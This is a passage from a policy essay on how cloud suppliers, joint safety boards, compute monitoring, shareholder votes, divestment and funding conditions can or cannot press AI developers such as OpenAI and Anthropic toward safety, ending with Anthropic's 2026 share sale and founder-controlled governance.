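A partner that competes with the developer may also want information to improve its own models. The FTC's staff found that one cloud company's internal documents described its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model became competitive. A developer could reasonably worry that a safety inspection would teach such a partner how to copy its methods. An independent assessor could reduce that risk by doing the inspection and giving the partner only the conclusions.

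Competition authorities are another obstacle. Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board while they were examining the partnership. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority concluded in March 2025 that Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI but did not control it, so it did not open a full merger investigation. A power to block OpenAI's releases, even on safety grounds, could make the relationship look more like control. A narrower right, such as access to test results, would be easier to defend.

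### The joint safety board

Microsoft and OpenAI once agreed on a formal check through their joint Deployment Safety Board, which grew out of a review process they set up in 2021. Microsoft said in October 2023 that the companies had agreed on capability thresholds, and that a model that crossed one needed a review before its first release. Staff recorded the risks they had identified, measured and tried to reduce, including the results of adversarial tests. This gave Microsoft a formal role before deployment, when there was still time to fix or delay a model.

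In late 2022 Microsoft tested a version of Bing in India that used an early version of GPT-4, without waiting for the board's approval. Kevin Roose reported the test in The New York Times in June 2024, based on an account by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Microsoft at first denied that the test had used OpenAI's models. After publication it confirmed that a small trial had included results from an early GPT-4 and that the board had not reviewed the trial beforehand, though the board gave approval later.

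OpenAI's management was not careful with the process either. Keach Hagey reported in The Wall Street Journal in 2025 that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told directors that the safety board had approved three additions to GPT-4. One director asked for proof and found that it had approved only one. The directors learned of the Indian test from an employee. Such episodes contributed to their decision to dismiss Altman in November 2023.

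The board depended on two companies that wanted to release products quickly, and no outsider could make them wait for its decision. Microsoft, which had the best chance to use the board to slow OpenAI down, went ahead without the board. Neither the October 2025 nor the April 2026 announcement mentions the board.

### Supplying computing power

Cloud companies can notice a large training run before the model is finished. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues (2024) proposed that governments regulate AI through these companies. The companies would protect models from theft, keep records of large customers, verify what those customers told regulators and enforce the rules, for example by suspending service.

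A cloud company could do much of this without reading its customers' data. It already knows how many chips a customer rents and for how long, and patterns in power use and network traffic can help it tell training from the everyday running of a finished model. It can roughly estimate the computation by multiplying the number of chips by their top speed, the share of that speed they reach and the time they run. For example, 50,000 chips with a top speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40% of that speed for 90 days, perform about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations. That is above the 10²⁶ threshold used in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI to identify the largest models.

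Such a record can show that a developer left a large training run out of its report to a regulator, but not whether the model is dangerous. A developer can also make the record harder to interpret by dividing its work among several clouds. Heim and colleagues therefore wanted cloud companies to support regulators, who could compare records from different providers.

Governments have taken up little of the proposal. Biden's order required the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies report foreign customers who trained very large models. The department proposed a rule in January 2024 but had not finalized it when President Trump revoked the order a year later. California's legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, that would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who might be training the most expensive models and to be able to shut down the machines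 those customers were using. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, and the AI safety law he signed a year later left those duties out. The European Union's AI Act places its duties for general-purpose models on developers, not on the companies that rent computing power to them.

Cloud companies can still enforce their own terms, as two cases outside AI development show. In September 2025, Microsoft stopped some services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry after The Guardian reported that the unit was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Azure. Microsoft said its privacy commitments had kept it from looking at the data itself, so it relied on journalists to learn that it should use its right to act. In January 2021, Amazon stopped hosting the social network Parler because Parler had failed to remove violent posts. Parler returned about a month later with a different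 host.

A leading AI developer could not switch cloud providers as easily as a social network, because it needs far more computing power and suppliers have little to spare. 張, citing a Wall Street Journal report, writes that Anthropic told investors it was struggling to get enough capacity from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which increasingly treat it as a rival. That scarcity gives each supplier leverage over Anthropic, even though it uses several.

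Long contracts limit this leverage. Anthropic must pay at least $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft over roughly the next seven to ten years, whether or not it uses the capacity, according to Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. It can cancel the Amazon contract only if Amazon commits a serious breach and fails to fix it. If Amazon suspended service over safety without a contractual right to do so, it might commit such a breach and release Anthropic from a commitment that makes up about 19% of Amazon's contracted future cloud revenue. However, one cloud company told the FTC that it could resell a developer's unused capacity or use it internally, which would reduce the loss.

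One supplier has publicly claimed a safety condition on the computing power it leases to a developer. In May 2026 SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI, leased Anthropic its Colossus 1 data centre, with about 220,000 Nvidia chips. In posts that Willison reproduced, Elon Musk wrote that he had spent time with senior Anthropic staff to learn how they made sure Claude was good for humanity. He added that SpaceX could "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". According to Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*, the official announcement did not include this condition, and it is unclear whether the contract does. Musk did not define harm or name anyone else who would judge it, and his own company sells a competing model.

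SpaceX may not need the condition. The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* reported that Musk later described the deal as a 180-day lease, after which either side could cancel with 90 days' notice. He said SpaceX might want the machines back if computing power became very scarce. On those terms, SpaceX could withdraw them from a reckless developer without proving harm, but it could also withdraw them from a careful developer because it needed them for Grok.

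## How investors can press for safety, and what limits them

SpaceX can take back its machines because it owns them, but a shareholder owns only part of the developer. The shareholder's influence depends on the votes attached to the shares, how many other people would buy them, and how badly the developer needs more money.

Cihon, Schuett and Baum write that investors can press a company by raising concerns privately with management, voting on resolutions, replacing directors, selling their shares or suing. Investors can also attach conditions to new money, which matters more for AI developers than for most companies because AI developers need so much of it.

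### Persuading, voting and suing

Private persuasion requires few resources, but outsiders can rarely tell whether it worked. Managers listen partly because of what the investor might do next. New York City's comptroller, Mark Levine, who oversees the city's pension funds, pressed the AI company Palantir for an independent human rights inquiry in early 2026. He planned to work with state treasurers to strengthen such requests, according to *NYC Comptroller on corporate stewardship escalation, Israel bonds re-entry* (2026).

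If persuasion fails, an investor can propose a shareholder resolution, which all shareholders with voting rights can vote on. The result usually does not bind management, but companies often follow resolutions that pass, and some change their conduct after ones that fail.

In 2019 a group of Amazon shareholders asked the board to stop selling Rekognition, the company's facial recognition service, to government agencies. Amazon tried to keep the proposal off the ballot, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, did not allow it. The proposed ban won 2.4% of the vote. A milder proposal for an independent study won 27.5%, and a similar one in 2020 won roughly 30%. Many more shareholders were willing to ask for information than to give up sales. Amazon stopped selling the service to police two weeks after the 2020 meeting, but the vote may have had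 little to do with it, because protests over George Floyd's murder were under way and IBM had just left the market.

Later proposals about AI have followed the same pattern. In 2024, 37.5% of votes at Apple supported a report on its use of AI and its ethical guidelines, and about 36% at Microsoft supported a report on where it gets its training data. Both failed. In December 2025 Microsoft's shareholders also rejected a proposal, backed by Norway's sovereign wealth fund, for a report on how well the company prevents customers from using its technology to violate human rights. None of these proposals would have required a company to test a model for dangerous abilities or delay its release.

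Founders who hold most of the votes can block a proposal even if most other shareholders support it. Many technology companies give founders shares with ten votes each and sell shares with one vote each to the public. A founder with 10% of the shares then casts 100 votes for every 90 cast by everyone else, or about 53% of the total. If a resolution at such a company wins 30% of the total vote, almost two-thirds of the outside votes may have supported it. At Alphabet, Google's parent company, the investment manager Hermes and other investors proposed a board committee to oversee risks to society. The proposal failed, partly because Alphabet's founders, who hold a majority of the votes, did not support it.

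US regulators have also made it easier for companies to leave proposals off the ballot. In February 2025 the SEC's staff withdrew guidance that had protected proposals on issues of broad social importance, and told companies to consider whether an issue mattered to their own business. In November 2025 the staff stopped reviewing most requests to exclude proposals for the season ending in September 2026. A company could get a letter of no objection by stating that it had a reasonable basis for leaving a proposal out. Shareholders could still sue, but that costs far more than filing a proposal. Under these rules, Amazon might have kept the Rekognition vote off its ballot.

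Replacing directors gives investors more power than a resolution, because the board appoints the chief executive, but it is expensive and uncertain. Cihon, Schuett and Baum cite a count of 205 activist campaigns in 2019 that won only 76 board seats. A small investor can sometimes succeed with help from larger ones. In 2021 the fund Engine No. 1 owned about 0.02% of ExxonMobil and won three seats because big index funds voted with it. Such a campaign could not succeed at a company whose founders hold most of the votes.

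Shareholders can sue without a majority, and settlements can change how a company behaves. Alphabet settled shareholder suits over sexual harassment in 2020 by promising $310 million for diversity programmes and limiting its use of forced arbitration. It is harder to sue over safety before anything has gone wrong. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose. Under Delaware law, holders of $2 million in stock can sue a listed company of this kind for neglecting that balance. They would probably lose, because a court will accept any informed decision by disinterested directors unless no sensible person would have approved it.

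### Selling the shares

Investors who can't change a company can sell their stakes in it. If enough of them sell, its share price should fall and new capital become more expensive.

Suppose that investors with a share *d* of all wealth refuse to hold a stock. The others must hold all of it, and they want a higher return for the added risk. In a simple model, the return they require rises by

γσ²(1 − ρ²) · w · d/(1 − d)

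Here γ is investors' aversion to risk, σ is the stock's volatility, ρ is its correlation with other assets, and *w* is its share of the market. The last fraction measures how much more of the stock each remaining investor must hold. If 10% of investors refuse to hold the stock, the others hold about 11% more each, and if half refuse, the others hold twice as much. The formula includes 1 − ρ² because investors can offset the risk that the stock shares with other assets by holding less of those assets.

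With illustrative inputs of γ = 3, σ = 0.4, ρ = 0.7 and *w* = 2%, a boycott by investors holding 10% of wealth raises the required return by about 0.05 percentage points, and a boycott by investors holding half raises it by about 0.5 points. If the stock's price equals next year's cash flow divided by the gap between the required return and the growth rate, and that gap starts at 5%, the first boycott lowers the price by about 1%, which few companies would change a product to avoid. The second lowers it by about 9%.

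Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen (2021) reach a similar conclusion in *The Impact of Impact Investing*. They calculate that socially conscious investors would need to hold more than 80% of all investable wealth to raise the cost of capital by one percentage point for the companies they avoid. They advise such investors to buy shares and vote them.

*Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) explains why voting can do more than selling shares. Suppose a precaution costs a company $100 million and prevents $1 billion of harm to others. A shareholder who owns a millionth of the company pays only $100 of the cost, so even someone who cares very little about strangers should vote for it. If most investors are even slightly socially responsible, voting produces the best outcome for society, whereas selling does so only if everyone cares a great deal. If most investors are selfish,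 selling works better than voting, though neither generally achieves the best outcome. But the case for voting assumes that a majority of investors can win a vote, which they cannot do at a company its founders control.

Private developers may be hurt more when an investor refuses to fund them, because they have fewer possible funders. When OpenAI sought $40 billion in 2025, the Japanese investment company SoftBank expected to provide $30 billion. If SoftBank had refused, the other funders would have had to provide four times as much, and some might not have had the money. Cihon, Schuett and Baum likewise expected investors to have the most influence over smaller private companies.

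### Conditions on new money

OpenAI's investors had no vote when the board of the nonprofit that controlled the company dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. The venture capital firm Thrive Capital had been about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the dismissal put the purchase in doubt. Investors pressed for Altman's return, and some looked into suing the board. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, offered to hire Altman and any colleagues who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to accept. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him had left the board.

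The nonprofit kept all its legal rights, but its directors had learned that using the most important one, the right to remove the chief executive, could leave them in charge of a company with no staff. The board had accused Altman of not being candid and had not cited a particular danger, so the episode was not simply a contest between safety and profit. But a future board that wanted to remove a chief executive over safety would face the same threat.

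Investors then put their demands into contracts. Those who gave OpenAI $6.6 billion in October 2024 could ask for their money back if it did not convert to a more conventional for-profit structure within two years. SoftBank's March 2025 terms would have cut the $40 billion funding to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. OpenAI's restructuring plan at the time would have ended the nonprofit's control.

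The attorneys general of California and Delaware were an obstacle because they supervise charities and could have challenged the plan. After talks with them, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control. The final terms were agreed that October, and SoftBank paid its investment in full. Under those terms, the nonprofit received about 26% of the company and kept the right to appoint the company's directors, and the nonprofit's safety committee can halt a release.

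Conditions on funding can be very powerful, since SoftBank's helped to reorganise OpenAI, one of the world's largest AI developers, within a year. But SoftBank used its condition to get a structure that suited investors, while public officials obtained the safety terms. Those terms may not last, as Fortune (2026) in June quoted a warning that OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to change the agreement if its structure got in the way of a stock market listing.

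### Anthropic's share sale

Anthropic's listing in November 2026 gave investors an unusual chance to demand safety measures before investing. In September, SOC Investment Group, which works with union pension funds, called on the company to delay the share sale over safety concerns. In October it asked the arranging banks, including Goldman Sachs, JP Morgan and Morgan Stanley, to postpone the sale. On 10 November it urged prospective investors to be cautious.

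Pressure through another company has worked before. In 2020 investors with a combined $620 billion in assets asked FedEx to cut ties with Washington's American football team unless the team dropped its name, a slur against Native Americans. FedEx, whose name was on the team's stadium, publicly asked for the change. Less than two weeks later the team announced that it would drop the name. The banks were in a weaker position than FedEx, because others would gladly have replaced any bank that withdrew, and they had large fees to lose. Amazon, Google and Microsoft might be better targets, because their shareholders can propose resolutions about how the companies check Anthropic's safety.

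Levine joined in mid-October, asking Dario Amodei to pause the sale until the company had dealt with concerns about safety, governance and the pace of development. The company opened talks with Levine within days. On 15 October it announced that it would give METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. Levine's letter probably did not cause the METR decision, because Amodei had already proposed outside auditors for the leading developers in September, according to 金融界's *纽约市主计长莱文致信Anthropic首席执行官，要求充分解决AI安全与治理问题前暂停IPO* (2026). Levine also had little leverage, because New York's pension funds held about $330 billion but their stake in Anthropic was worth less than $10 million, according to 华尔街见闻's *报道：纽约市主计长敦促Anthropic暂停推进IPO*, which cited CNBC.

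On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement calling it "not a safe AI company". The signatories include Oliver Hart, co-author of the paper on selling and voting (Constantin, 2026, *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*). The organisers accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while presenting it to investors as a core advantage. They also accused the company of lobbying to weaken safety bills and of revising its safety policy in February to remove its commitments to pause unilaterally.

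Anthropic had defended itself against similar criticism in September. It pointed to its tests for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology, and told reporters that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company is willing to host outside evaluators whatever its rivals do, but wants any slowdown to cover the whole industry.

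Anthropic's initial public offering went ahead on schedule. The company sold about $81 billion of shares at $83 each, and the price rose 17% on the first day, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Some investors may have stayed away for safety reasons, but others bought more than enough shares to replace them.

The sale also made Anthropic less dependent on conditional funding. Google bought about $10 billion of stock at the same time, which halved the $20 billion in conditional funding it was still offering, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026).

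### Who can overrule Anthropic's managers

The new shareholders have very little say in how Anthropic runs. In Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for the sale, the company describes how it divides control:

- The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, elects a majority of the board, currently four of seven seats.
- A company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors.
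- Public shareholders have one vote per share, but never more than 49.9% in total.
- Amazon, Google and other business partners mostly hold shares without votes.

The founders' share carries no right to profits, and it lapses if fewer than three founders remain for 90 days. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that if most of the founders cannot agree, the share's votes are divided in the same proportions as the public's. Otherwise, public shareholders generally cannot change the outcome of any vote.

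They also have little power to make the trust do its job. To enforce the trust agreement in court, outside investors must have held at least 10% of the relevant voting shares for a year and must keep them throughout the case, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026). At the first-day valuation of about $1.75 trillion, such a holding would cost roughly $100 billion, almost a third of the assets of New York City's pension funds. Investors who first bought in the November sale cannot qualify before November 2027.

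Investors had more power before the listing, when a large enough majority of them could have ended the trust and Anthropic needed shareholders' approval for the founders' new share. They had little financial reason to object. In 2025, 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States had more than one class of shares. Since 1980, such companies have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, according to figures Lichtenberg cites.

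Anthropic defends founder control by saying that its founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", as quoted in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026). Under founder control, shareholders cannot replace the board for delaying a profitable model or for rushing a dangerous one. This arrangement therefore helps safety only if the people in control care more about it than investors do.

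Outside investors bought Anthropic's stock eagerly despite the warnings, and at other companies most shareholders have voted against even modest proposals on AI, so a more powerful public shareholder base might well have pushed for faster releases. However, neither the trust nor the founders prevented the weakening of the safety policy in February, when Anthropic was still private. Mowshowitz adds that the founders can overrule the trust if employees side with them, and he thinks the trust serves good governance more than AI safety.

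Rohan Sharma, who works on international AI standards, proposes that investors check whether someone has the authority to pause a release, whether the company can afford a 90-day delay, and whether managers face consequences for bypassing a safeguard.

Anthropic does not fully meet the first part. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the safety policy, normally decide whether a risk assessment is good enough. The board and the trust must also approve the assessment if it relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks. Sharma wants a rule that stops the chief executive from going ahead before explaining the decision.

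Anthropic should be able to afford a short delay. Mowshowitz puts its cash before the sale at $131 billion and its third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, so it could lose a quarter's revenue and still pay its bills. A longer delay would be harder. *The SEC Should Block Anthropic’s IPO to Protect the Public* (Scherer, 2026) puts the company's spending commitments at nearly $900 billion, most of them stretching into the 2030s, and Anthropic can meet them only if it keeps growing.

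Investors have the least leverage over what happens when a company bypasses its safety procedures. Sharma recommends that any bypass be reported directly to a board committee and that the company set penalties in advance. Public shareholders can request these measures but cannot require them.

Roberto Tallarita, a professor at Harvard Law School, doubts that any such arrangement is enough. After OpenAI's crisis, he argued in *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023) that companies' own governance cannot be relied on to control catastrophic risk and that public regulation is needed. Most of the people a catastrophe would harm own no shares and have no seat on the trust. A regulator could act for them, and could make every developer delay at once so that none would fall behind its rivals by being careful.
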